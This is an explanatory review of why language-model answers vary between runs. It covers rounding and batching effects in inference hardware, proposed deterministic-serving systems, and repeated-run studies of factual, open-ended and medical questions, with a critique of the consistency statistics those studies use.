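| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

A standard deviation of 9.15 points over 12 settings means that the best and worst settings were more than 17 points apart. But the competition has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. On a test of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was 1.04 points. Much of the 9.15-point deviation is therefore due to the small size of the test, though some variation remained on the larger one.

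The text varied far more than the scores. On the 500 problems, more than 90 percent of this model's answers differed somewhere between settings in BF16, compared with 2.2 percent in FP32. On the competition problems in BF16, the length of its answers to a single problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens across settings, compared with 211 for the Qwen model without reasoning training.

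FP32 is the simplest remedy, but it doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It uses 34 percent less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4 percent of answers diverged.

Changing the type of GPU causes more variation than changing the load on one. Cooper and colleagues ran three models on four tests using three types of Nvidia GPU. In BF16, the text differed between at least two GPU types for 31 to 100 percent of problems, depending on the model and test. Different GPUs use different kernels, and their specialized circuits for matrix multiplication round differently from one generation to the next. Moving a model to newer hardware is therefore likely to change some of its temperature-zero answers.

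Extra precision makes swaps rarer but doesn't eliminate them. Cooper and colleagues measured the gap between the top two scores at 2.6 million tokens and found no gap size below which near ties disappear. Cutting the rounding error to a tenth cuts the number of swaps to about a tenth.

### Which tokens are at risk

*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, January 2026) examined token probabilities instead of the finished text. The researchers ran four models on four types of processor, including one made by Huawei, and repeated each configuration 50 times while changing the other requests in the batch. The probability moved by less than 0.01 percentage points for about 90 percent of the candidate tokens, but by as much as 5 points for about 1 percent.

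The large movements were concentrated in tokens with a probability of roughly 20 to 80 percent. The scores of confident and doubtful tokens are equally noisy, but because of how software turns scores into probabilities, the noise has little effect on the probabilities when one candidate is far ahead. With only two candidates, a small change in the gap between their scores moves the first one's probability *p* by about *p*(1 − *p*) times that change. A change of 0.1 therefore moves a 50 percent token by 2.5 percentage points but a 99 percent token by only 0.1.

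Only some tokens in the 20 to 80 percent range can flip at temperature zero. An 80 percent token leads a 20 percent rival by about 1.39 on the score scale, far more than the gaps at which tokens flipped in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared a small Qwen model's top choice at 32,640 points in ordinary text, with each text processed once alone and once in a batch of 32. Using FP16, the top token changed at 62 points, or 0.19 percent. The gap at each of these points had been below 0.05, which for two candidates means a split no wider than about 51 to 49.

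The wider range found by Fu and colleagues matters more when the temperature is above zero. Rounding then changes the odds of each draw, so the answer can change even with the same random numbers. They suggest that counting the tokens with middling probabilities in a single run may be enough to estimate how exposed an answer is to rounding. This would be useful if it worked, but they did not test how well the count predicts conflicting conclusions.

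The studies disagree on whether larger batches make answers vary more. Fu and colleagues found that variation grew with batch size, Yuan and colleagues found more variation in small batches, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no difference between batches of 2 and 64. They used different models, hardware and measures, and the kernels chosen for each combination may explain the disagreement. We do not yet have a good basis for telling users that answers are less stable at busy times of day.

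A test can also miss the problem by accident. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching changed the score gaps at more than half of the points in 384-token texts when the batch size was 8 or 16. In 512-token texts, it changed none, because the kernels for that length happened to add the numbers in the same order at every batch size tested. Someone who tested only 512-token texts would have concluded that the model was deterministic.

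### Remedies proposed in 2026

Batch-invariant kernels slow down every request on a server, including those that don't need repeatable answers. Gond and colleagues measured this with 11 simultaneous requests, only one of which needed a deterministic answer. Turning on the deterministic mode of SGLang, a widely used program for running models, cut the server's output from 931 tokens a second to 415.

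Their alternative, LLM-42, lets the server generate tokens in the ordinary fast way and checks them afterwards. The steps are:

1. The server generates a few dozen tokens, using whatever batch sizes are convenient.
2. A second pass of the same model recomputes those tokens in a group of fixed size, so the order of addition is always the same.
3. If the tokens match, the server releases them to the user.
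4. If they don't, the server keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, takes the second pass's token at that point, and discards the rest.

The second pass also replaces the stored intermediate results from the first, so hidden rounding differences cannot affect later tokens. Checking is much faster than generating because the model can process all the tokens in the group at once. In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens a second. More than half of requests needed no correction, and even when every request had to be deterministic, the server recomputed at most 11 percent of tokens. The tests used one Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

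Besides load, the way a server handles a prompt can vary. It may process a long prompt in one piece or several, and it may reuse stored results from an earlier prompt with the same opening. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines determinism for the whole system as the requirement that two requests with the same prompt and random-number state get scores identical to the last bit at every position both reach. The model and configuration must stay fixed, but the scores must not depend on anything else the server is doing.

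They used this definition to test the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another popular program, and found that the results depended on the model. On a Llama model, vLLM's mode passed every comparison, while SGLang's passed with one attention kernel and failed with another. On Google's Gemma3-4B, both modes failed some comparisons of every type. With one kernel, vLLM's batch-invariant mode matched only 193 of 296 pairs when only the batch changed. These differences were in the bits of the scores, and many may never have changed a token.

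Vosti, the system that Qin and colleagues built, passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. They also wrote a software-checked proof that scheduling and stored results cannot change a request's scores. The proof relies on some components they did not verify, including the compiler that turns their code into GPU instructions. Vosti generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but was slower than SGLang's deterministic modes and both programs' default modes.

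LLM-42 and Vosti provide repeatability on a given setup. Cooper and colleagues aim for reproducibility across GPU types with ReproFuse, a set of kernels whose order of addition depends only on the dimensions of the calculation. They avoid the specialized circuits that round differently between GPU generations. In seven direct tests, the kernels' results were identical on all three GPU types, while LayerCast's never matched on all three. In full runs, ReproFuse removed every difference in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test. In the remaining combination, one token differed in one problem, which didn't change the final answer. The difference came from one GPU type's attention kernel, which ReproFuse does not replace.

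Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried changing the model instead of the server. During fine-tuning, they added a penalty whenever the gap between the top two scores was too small. They set the required gap at twice the largest shift that batching normally caused, because batching could lower the top score and raise the second score by that shift at the same time. On school mathematics problems, swaps fell by 35 percent compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and the share of answers that diverged fell from 53.8 to 38.1 percent. Accuracy also fell, from 35.9 to 33.1 percent.

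The remaining swaps happened at the same gaps as before, because training does not change the hardware. The benefit did not carry over to programming problems, and all the trained models had fewer than half a billion parameters. A more basic objection is that the penalty pushes the model to favor its top token more strongly whether or not that token is right, so it can make an uncertain model look confident.

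| Remedy | Cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels (Thinking Machines) | 62% more running time in the improved version | Same result at any batch size, if every kernel in use is batch-invariant |
| LLM-42 (Gond and colleagues) | Grows with the share of requests that need it | Same output under any load, on one type of GPU |
| Vosti (Qin and colleagues) | Slower than ordinary serving | Identical scores for a fixed model and configuration, with a machine-checked proof |
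| ReproFuse (Cooper and colleagues) | 32-bit arithmetic, though 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast | Identical results across GPU types, except in attention and a few other steps |
| Margin training (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty) | 2.9 points of accuracy, with no slowdown | None, only fewer swaps |

LLM-42 looks like the most practical of these for someone who runs a model on one type of hardware and needs repeatable answers only for audits or software tests. Vosti offers the strongest guarantee, and ReproFuse is the only one designed for a mixture of GPUs.

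### What providers offer

Customers of a commercial service cannot install any of these remedies themselves. They are most likely to find a seed setting, which controls the random draws but not the arithmetic that produces the probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal note that providers that offer a seed may promise only "best-effort" determinism, because their hardware and software can change. They cite OpenAI documentation from 2023, which is weak evidence about current products.

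Some newer models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Fable 5.1, do not offer greedy decoding. Even if the provider made its arithmetic deterministic, these models' answers would still vary unless customers could also fix the sampling seed.

Organizations that run open-weight models on their own servers can use the deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang. SGLang's mode also makes random sampling repeatable, because it computes each draw from the seed in a way that batching does not affect. DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels into the software it uses to train its V4 model, according to Qin and colleagues. But Gond and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that deterministic serving was still largely confined to debugging and verification, and they suspected its overhead was the reason.

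### Further causes in consumer apps

Assistant apps usually use random sampling by default, which probably matters much more to their users than rounding error. If a single token settles the answer and its two options have probabilities of 80 and 20 percent, sampling alone makes two runs conflict 32 percent of the time. A rounding error that shifted the probabilities to 78 and 22 percent would raise that to 34 percent.

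The app may also give the model different text each time, even though the user typed the same question. Hydari and Iqbal list several ways this can happen:

- A web search may return different pages, or the same pages with new content.
- The app may add remembered details from earlier conversations.
- The service may route the request to a different model or model version.
- A tool may fail or time out on one run and work on the next.

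Neither a fixed seed nor temperature zero prevents any of these. Strictly, the second run isn't a rerun, because the model received different input.

The current date can also change a model's answers. The standard template for one of the Llama models that Cooper and colleagues tested inserts the date into the hidden instructions before the user's question. When their tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6 percent of problems diverged that would otherwise have matched. The researchers had to rule out this effect before attributing any differences to hardware, and they fixed the date for all their reported results, which a user comparing answers from different days cannot do.

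### What determinism cannot do

A deterministic server gives the same answer every time, but that answer may be wrong. Qin and colleagues state this limit in their definition, which a system can meet even if it outputs tokens that the model would not have produced if computed correctly. A correctly computed model can still be wrong, and then every user who asks the same question gets the same error.

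Engineers can make a model's output repeatable by fixing the order in which it adds numbers. When two tokens are nearly tied, that order can decide which one ranks first, and a different order would have been equally valid. Getting the same token every time is therefore not evidence that it is the better choice.

When inference is fully deterministic, repeating a question at temperature zero provides no new information, because every run gives the same answer. Seeded sampling avoids this problem because someone can ask the question with twenty different seeds, see how the answers divide, and later replay any of them exactly.

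## Repeated-run tests on factual questions

Sampling and rounding can both change a model's answer. To measure how often this happens, researchers ask questions with known correct answers several times each and count how many get conflicting conclusions. Their figures range from about 1 percent of questions to more than 90 percent. Much of that range comes from differences in the questions, the number of runs and how much the model writes before it answers.

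### Ten runs at temperature zero

Atil and colleagues ran one of the first systematic tests in 2024. They picked eight multiple-choice tasks at random from two standard collections, with 100 to 282 questions per task, and gave them to five models. They set the temperature to zero, fixed the seed and ran each model on each task ten times, both with and without a few worked examples in the prompt. The models ran on shared services, where batching can change the arithmetic. When the researchers ran the smallest model on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimizations, its answers stopped varying.

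The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model picked the same option in all ten runs when the prompt included worked examples. The navigation questions ask whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point.

| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 96.4 | 99.6 | 96.0 | 98.4 | 84.8 |
| European history | 94.5 | 81.2 | 82.4 | 73.3 | 55.2 |
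| Professional accounting | 91.1 | 66.7 | 89.0 | 69.5 | 23.4 |
| College mathematics | 89.0 | 50.0 | 22.0 | 25.0 | 7.0 |

Overall scores also varied between runs, with a model's best run beating its worst by 5 to 15 percentage points on some tasks. The paper's abstract also mentions a gap of up to 70 points, which is easy to misread because it compares two hypothetical runs. The hypothetical best run gets a question right if any of the ten actual runs did, and the hypothetical worst run gets it wrong if any of them did.

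The gap between these two imaginary runs equals the share of questions that the model answered correctly on some runs and incorrectly on others. For GPT-4o on college mathematics, the two scores were 88 and 44 percent, so the model switched between right and wrong answers on 44 percent of the questions. Its answers varied on 50 percent of the questions, so on the other 6 percent it only switched from one wrong option to another. Mixtral switched between right and wrong answers on 72 percent of the questions.

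Models were less stable when they wrote longer replies. When the prompt included worked examples, they were more stable on the tasks where they were more accurate. GPT-3.5 was an exception on college mathematics, where its stability was 89 percent but its median accuracy was only 38 percent. Without the examples, its stability on the same questions fell to 46 percent. The examples may have led it to reply more briefly, since its ten replies were word-for-word identical for 76 percent of the questions with examples and for only 10 percent without them.

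### Small and medium-sized models

All five of those models are now obsolete, and most people don't use assistants at temperature zero. In September 2025, Pinhanez and colleagues tested open-weight models with random sampling, running a four-option general-knowledge test ten times at each of three temperatures. The table gives the percentage of questions that met their standard of nine matching answers.

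| Model | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53 | 25 | 11 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 74 | 49 | 34 |
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 79 | 62 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-instruct | 96 | 91 | 87 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98 | 96 | 94 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-instruct | 99 | 98 | 98 |

The three larger models were far more stable than the small ones at every temperature. The researchers infer from this that inconsistency is mostly a problem of small models, but they warn that larger models are more likely to have seen the test questions during training. A model that has memorized an answer will repeat it more reliably than one that has to work it out.

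Mixtral's results are hard to reconcile with the earlier study, where it gave the same answer ten times on only 7 percent of the college mathematics questions, even at temperature zero. The questions and thresholds differed, but the length of the replies probably matters more. Pinhanez and colleagues cut most replies off after three tokens, so the model had to name a letter at once. Atil and colleagues let the models write more, which lets small differences grow. Stability on a forced choice of letter may therefore be a poor predictor of how stable an assistant is when it works through a problem before answering.

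### Newer models

Few published studies have rerun short factual questions on current frontier models. The closest evidence comes from tests of true-or-false judgments, logic problems and school arithmetic, mostly on models that have since been replaced.

Mesut Cicek of Washington State University and colleagues tested ChatGPT on 719 hypotheses from business research papers. They asked ten times, in identical words, whether research supported each one. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT* gives the main results:

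| | GPT-3.5 (2024) | GPT-5 mini (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 76.5% | 80.0% |
| Consistency | 80.2% | 86.8% |
| Correct in all ten runs | 66.3% | 72.9% |

If "consistency" here means ten matching answers, ChatGPT gave the same wrong answer ten times on 13.9 percent of the hypotheses in both years. In that case, the newer model gave mixed answers on fewer hypotheses but got just as many wrong all ten times. SciTechDaily's *ChatGPT Was Asked the Same Question 10 Times. The Answers Kept Changing* reports that ChatGPT was consistent in about 73 percent of cases, but that figure is the share it always got right, which excludes consistent mistakes.

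ChatGPT also correctly identified only 16.4 percent of the unsupported hypotheses in 2025, so it usually answered yes to them. A model that always answered yes would be perfectly consistent, so some of the measured consistency may reflect this tendency rather than an ability to tell which hypotheses are supported.

Reasoning models have been more consistent on logic problems. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 three times on each of 203 problems at temperature 1. GPT-5 gave the same answer all three times on 93.6 percent of the problems, and DeepSeek-R1 did so on 92.1 percent. If GPT-5's answers split two to one on all the remaining problems, a person who asked it a random problem twice would get conflicting answers about 4 percent of the time.

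School arithmetic at temperature zero produced even fewer changes. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports two identical runs of four models on 6,596 wordings of 902 word problems. Answers to between 1.2 and 2.3 percent of the wordings changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. On the original wordings, Qwen3 8B changed on 2.0 percent of the problems when it answered directly and on 0.9 percent when it reasoned first. The difference is only about ten problems, but it suggests that a long chain of reasoning does not necessarily make the final answer less stable.

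More runs reveal more instability. *Route-Verify-Vote* (2026) compared sixteen answers to each of 1,000 reasoning questions. All sixteen agreed on 457 questions, and at least one differed on the other 543. Most of those 543 still had a clear favorite, with the most common answer leading the runner-up by at least seven votes on 342 of them. The lead was two votes or fewer on only 90.

### Questions without a fixed list of answers

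A model that must choose from four options can give only four different answers. Real questions often ask for an explanation or a summary, and there is some evidence that answers to these vary more.

In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants*, the eight DeepSeek runs of one form had an average similarity of 0.664, but similarity varied widely by type of question.

| Type of question | Number of questions | Mean similarity |
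|---|---|---|
| Factual | 1 | 0.921 |
| Descriptive ("what data did the authors use?") | 23 | 0.750 |
| Evaluative ("how good is the reporting?") | 5 | 0.586 |
| Explanatory ("why did they choose it?") | 13 | 0.551 |

The factual category contains only the publication reference, so the comparison between descriptive and explanatory questions is much better supported.

Rewording alone lowers the similarity score, so a score of 0.551 does not mean that 45 percent of the explanations conflicted. The researchers give an example in which a person and DeepSeek both replied that a question did not apply, but in different words. An explanation can also be worded in many more ways than a publication reference, so explanations would score lower even if their meaning never changed. The study shows that explanations vary more, but not that they contradict one another more.

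Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi came closer to measuring changes in content in *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (October 2026). They reported giving eight frontier models the same 100 customer-support records and asking three questions about them, such as what the top three customer complaints were. They asked each question ten times with the providers' default settings and used software to match themes with similar meanings across runs.

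The main measure, *theme churn*, is the share of themes in two lists that have no match in the other list. If two lists of five have two themes in common, six of the ten themes are unmatched and the churn is 0.6. Even Claude Fable 5, which had the lowest churn at 0.616, kept only about two themes in five from one run to the next. GLM 5.2 was next at 0.657, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.706. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest churn, at 0.877.

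These questions have no known correct answer, and two lists can divide the same complaints into different but equally reasonable groups. The result also depends on how strictly the software matches themes. In a second set of runs, Claude Fable 5's churn was 0.357 under the loosest rule and 0.812 under the strictest. Even if both lists are defensible, a company that asks for its top three complaints and gets a different three the next time has a practical problem.

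Bagal and colleagues found that sorting the records into fixed categories beforehand removed most of the variation. With Claude Opus 4.8 and 1,000 records, churn fell from 0.765 to 0.104. But someone has to create the categories first, and recreating them could bring the variation back.

Lists from consumer services also change from run to run. For *Ask Again* (2026), researchers repeatedly asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity for the same lists, collecting tens of thousands of answers. At most 0.062 percent of answer pairs, or about 1 in 1,600, had identical text. Most of the differences could be in wording alone, but the researchers also compared the lists themselves. The time between two answers had almost no effect on how similar their lists were, so gradual changes to the services probably do not explain the differences, at least over the few minutes that most of the tests lasted.

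Answers to questions about a model's own preferences can be especially unstable. In one example from *The Hot Mess of AI*, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two options on almost every run when asked about being disconnected. The researchers chose this example because it was among the most variable in their data, so it does not show how unstable answers typically are.

### How differences build up over several steps

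In a conversation, each reply becomes part of the text that the model reads before writing the next one. A small early difference can therefore affect every later reply.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested models by splitting complete instructions into pieces. In one school problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to make 60. In the conversation version, a second model plays the user and reveals one of these facts at a time. The researchers ran each task ten times and scored the results from 0 to 100. They defined *unreliability* as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of those scores.

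| Model and setting | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, full instructions at once | 17.8 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4o, over several turns | 35.8 | 29.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, full instructions at once | 16.0 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, over several turns | 38.5 | 30.5 |

Setting the temperature to zero removed most of the unreliability when the model received all the instructions at once, but much less of it in conversations, even though the simulated user also ran at temperature zero. The researchers attribute this to the way a single different token in an early turn can set off a chain of further differences.

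That is probably only part of the reason. The models often filled in missing information with guesses and then kept those guesses, so incomplete instructions also contributed. The simulated user could also phrase its messages differently from run to run, so these were not strictly reruns. The experiment is good evidence that a low temperature does not make conversations reliable, but it does not show how much of the unreliability comes from small differences that grow.

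Extra steps can have a similar effect within a single task. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, the researchers also had the models translate each problem into formal logic and then solve it in a separate step. The share of problems with three matching answers fell from 93.6 to 71.9 percent for GPT-5 and from 92.1 to 68.3 percent for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers traced the drop to the translations. In one run, a sentence beginning "Someone either advertises cleverly" became a claim about at least one person, and in another it became a claim about everyone.

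Instability compounds in long chains of decisions. Atil and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that makes four decisions in a row, each 95 percent stable. If the decisions vary independently, all four come out as usual only 81 percent of the time (0.95⁴).

### Steady scores can hide changing answers

Some studies have found very little variation between runs. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions*, Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek Chat 3.2 on 993 practice questions for a certificate in Scrum, a method of organizing software teams. They ran each model five times with each of three prompts, at default settings. For any one model and prompt, the best and worst runs' scores differed by 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points.

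Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, found similarly steady results in a more technical task. They asked GPT-5 to write examples that a software specification should accept or reject, based on 43 requirements such as "Only students can be enrolled in courses". In each of three runs, about 96 percent of the 258 examples were valid. But the number of valid examples stayed the same across runs for only 33 of the 43 requirements, and even for those, the examples themselves may have differed between runs.

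A total can stay the same because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. Suppose a model takes a ten-question test twice:

| Run | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 | Q8 | Q9 | Q10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 70% |
| Second | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 70% |

The score was 70 percent both times, but the answers to four of the ten questions changed. The answer to question 10 may also have changed from one wrong option to another without affecting the score.

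The small Llama model that Pinhanez and colleagues tested had a steady score but often changed its answers, both at temperature 1 and at 0.3. At 0.3, its accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.4 percentage points, yet 47 percent of the questions failed the nine-of-ten test.

Scores vary less between runs on longer tests because gains and losses on individual questions cancel out more completely. If a model has a 50 percent chance of answering each question correctly, its score has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points on a 30-question test and 1.6 points on a 1,000-question test. In both cases, about half of the questions change between right and wrong from one run to the next.

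The same arithmetic can give a rough estimate of the hidden changes. If answers to different questions vary independently, the expected share that switches between right and wrong from one run to another is 2*Ns*², where *N* is the number of questions and *s* is the standard deviation of the score, written as a fraction. In the Scrum study, standard deviations ranged from 0.1 to 0.583 points, which implies that between 0.2 and 7 percent of answers switched. Five runs are too few to measure a standard deviation precisely, and the formula misses changes from one wrong answer to another. But the estimate suggests that most of the Scrum answers were stable, which the steady scores alone could not show.

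## Repeated-run studies of medical answers

A patient who asks an assistant about a symptom usually acts on one answer, so a steady average across runs doesn't help much if that answer could have been the opposite. Researchers have rerun patient questions, medical examinations, triage cases and, most recently, software agents that order tests and drugs. Many of their papers conclude that the models are highly reproducible, often based on two or three runs per question and on statistics that can give almost the same number for very different rates of conflict.

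### Patient questions graded by doctors

In late November 2025, Abdessater, Sawaya and colleagues asked ChatGPT 16 questions about hard flaccid syndrome, a rare and poorly understood condition of the penis, then asked them again in new chats a few days later (*ChatGPT Responses in Hard Flaccid Syndrome*, 2026). Three urologists graded each answer from 1 (completely incorrect) to 4 (correct and comprehensive), and a fourth settled disagreements. The paper reports that 14 of the 16 final grades stayed the same.

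The paper's own table of grades rules this out. Seven of the 16 answers got the top grade in the first round and ten did in the second, so at least three grades changed and at most 13 (81 percent) stayed the same.

Some of the changes may have come from the graders. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, agreement between individual urologists was only 0.36 in the first round and 0.33 in the second. A new grade can therefore mean that the advice changed, or only that the urologists judged similar advice differently.

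A coarse grade can also stay the same while the advice changes. Half of the first-round answers were graded "correct but inadequate", and that grade could apply both to an answer that fails to say when to see a doctor and to a rerun that leaves out a drug's side effects. Running a question twice also misses most of the answers a model gives in a minority of runs.

*On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* tested a system that accepts a diagnosis without human review if repeated runs give sufficiently similar answers. At a strict threshold, the system accepted seven wrong diagnoses when each case was run three times, three when it was run five times, and one when it was run ten times. It also accepted slightly fewer cases overall as the number of runs rose, which may explain part of the drop in errors.

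Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Accuracy, Usefulness, and Safety of ChatGPT for Caregivers Seeking Information*, compared the texts of the answers instead of their grades. They gave ChatGPT-5.1 a set of 17 questions about congenital muscular torticollis, a tight neck muscle that tilts a baby's head, and repeated them three days later. The average similarity in meaning, measured by software, was 0.92 out of 1. But two replies about stretching a baby's neck can score as very similar even if only one says to stop when the baby is in pain. Ten clinicians graded the first set of answers and criticized some for leaving out cautions, but they did not grade the second set, so the study does not show whether the same cautions were missing again.

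A more direct method is to have people read the replies side by side. Gandini, Lindskog and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*, had three people submit nine questions about bone stress injuries to five assistants, using separate devices. Two reviewers compared each assistant's three replies to each question, scoring them 1 for substantial differences in meaning or information, 2 for minor variations, and 3 for nearly identical content. ChatGPT-5 averaged 2.56, and Perplexity, Gemini and Claude averaged between 2.17 and 2.22. Microsoft Copilot averaged 1.89, so its replies got more 1s than 3s.

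The reviewers agreed closely on these scores (0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement). In another part of the study, five experts rated how harmful each assistant's answers might be, and their agreement was only 0.29. Experts may find it easier to see that two answers differ than to agree on whether the difference could hurt someone.

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) found much more variation. A system based on a language model reviewed each patient's medication ten times, and a second model scored the reviews. The scores were highly consistent, with a standard deviation below 0.1, for only 27 of 190 patients. The second model's inconsistency explains little of this variation, because its scores varied only about a fifth as much when it scored the same reviews again.

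### Why 95 percent agreement can give a correlation of 0.59

In a study of chatbot answers about weight-loss surgery, ChatGPT-3.5 got the same score on both runs for 95 percent of questions, but the reported correlation between the runs was only 0.586. Izadi, Mosavari and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, asked seven chatbots the same 40 patient questions twice. Surgeons scored each answer from −1 (completely inaccurate or potentially harmful) to 3 (accurate and comprehensive). The paper appeared in February 2026, but the chatbots dated from late 2023, so the results are weak evidence of how current assistants perform.

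| Chatbot | Questions with the same score twice | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 95% | 0.586 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 92% | 0.541 |
| Bing | 62.5% | 0.574 |
| Perplexity | 62.5% | 0.540 |
| Claude | 62.5% | 0.362 |
| Bard | 50% | 0.212 |

The *intraclass correlation* compares how much scores vary between runs of the same question with how much they vary between questions. With two runs, the version that fits these results is 1 − *W*/*B*. *W* is the variance of a question's two scores, averaged over all questions, and *B* is twice the variance of the questions' average scores. If each question gets the same score in both runs, but scores differ between questions, *W* is zero and the correlation is 1.

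The averages that Izadi and colleagues published for each topic are enough to reconstruct ChatGPT-3.5's 80 scores, of which 74 were 3s, five were 2s and one was a 1. Two questions got a 2 both times. One question got a 3 and a 2, and another got a 3 and a 1. These two changes make *W* 0.0625. Because nearly every question got a perfect score, *B* is only 0.151, so 1 − *W*/*B* = 1 − 0.0625/0.151 = 0.586.

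If scores had changed on the same two questions but the other 38 had been split evenly between perfect scores and zeros, the correlation would have been 0.99. Bing's scores changed on 15 questions instead of two, but they also varied much more from question to question, so its correlation was almost the same as ChatGPT-3.5's.

The intraclass correlation helps show whether a test can reliably separate questions that a chatbot answers well from those it answers badly, but it does not measure how often a patient would get a different answer. The share of identical scores is a closer measure of that, although it still depends on the graders and misses changes that leave the grade the same. The reported correlation also describes the reliability of the average of two runs. For a single run, ChatGPT-3.5's correlation would be 0.41.

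### Examination questions repeated over days

Multiple-choice exams remove the problem of grading. *Accuracy and Repeatability of ChatGPT Based on a Set of Multiple-Choice Questions* (Kochanek, Skarzynski and Jedrzejczak, 2024) tested ChatGPT 3.5 and 4 on the same 30 questions about hearing tests 20 times each, with five runs on each of four days. ChatGPT 4 picked the same option in two runs on 85 to 88 percent of questions, whether the runs were minutes, a day or a week apart. ChatGPT 3.5 did so on 75 to 79 percent.

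ChatGPT 4 reached the examination's pass mark of 65 percent in 10 of the 20 runs, with scores ranging from 60 to 76.7 percent. A researcher who ran the test once could have reported either a pass or a fail.

Kochanek and colleagues also report *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects agreement for matches expected by chance. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by 1 minus the chance agreement, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If a model uses four options about equally often, two unrelated sets of answers match on about 25 percent of questions. Observed agreement of 87 percent then gives a kappa of (0.87 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or about 0.83. The study found kappas of 0.81 to 0.84 within a single day.

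For *ChatGPT's Response Consistency*, Funk, Hoch and colleagues (2024) entered 450 practice questions for US medical students into both versions of ChatGPT three times in the summer of 2023. ChatGPT 4's accuracy barely changed between runs, at 86.4, 85.8 and 84.9 percent, but the model answered 66 of the questions correctly on some runs and incorrectly on others.

Niu, Tang and colleagues (2026) did the same with newer models in *Performance of deepseek-R1 and ChatGPT-5.4 thinking*, using about 3,900 questions from Chinese examinations for medical laboratory staff. They used the ordinary web apps with web search turned off and left at least 24 hours between sessions. The table combines their counts for four examination papers and shows them beside the results from 2023.

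| Questions answered correctly | ChatGPT 3.5 | ChatGPT 4 | DeepSeek-R1 | ChatGPT-5.4 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In all three runs | 44.9% | 77.8% | 90.0% | 84.9% |
| In one or two runs | 26.9% | 14.7% | 4.4% | 6.7% |
| In none | 28.2% | 7.6% | 5.6% | 8.4% |

The newer models switched between right and wrong answers less often. Both studies used three runs, so the number of runs does not explain the difference, but the examinations differed. The Chinese questions came from 2015 to 2024 and are widely available online, so the models may have memorized some of the answers.

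Niu and colleagues report kappas between 0.72 and 0.84 and describe both models as highly consistent. These kappas are similar to those for ChatGPT 4 in the hearing study, but the rates of disagreement are very different. On the first of the four papers, ChatGPT-5.4 Thinking gave mixed results on 52 of 972 questions, so two sessions matched on whether it was right or wrong for 96.4 percent of questions. Because it was right about 90 percent of the time, unrelated sessions would have matched on 81.4 percent, which gives a kappa of 0.81. In the hearing study, a kappa of about 0.82 corresponded to disagreement on roughly 13 percent of questions, compared with 3.6 percent here.

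The calculation also shows that the published kappa for this paper was based on whether each answer was right or wrong, not on which option the model picked, so a switch from one wrong option to another did not count as a change.

Kappa can be especially misleading when one answer dominates. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* compared diagnoses at temperatures of 0 and 0.1. One configuration gave matching diagnoses in 95.8 percent of cases but had a low kappa because its diagnoses were unevenly distributed. Reporting only kappa can therefore make a stable model look unstable, so readers also need the raw agreement rate.

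Some recent systems are very stable on multiple-choice questions. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) ran 1,273 questions three times. The least stable model gave the same answer every time on 92.3 percent of the questions, and four others did so on all of them. A model called JEV repeated its answer on 98.1 percent of questions, but the probability it assigned to that answer stayed exactly the same on only 45 percent. Most of the changes in probability were too small to change its answer.

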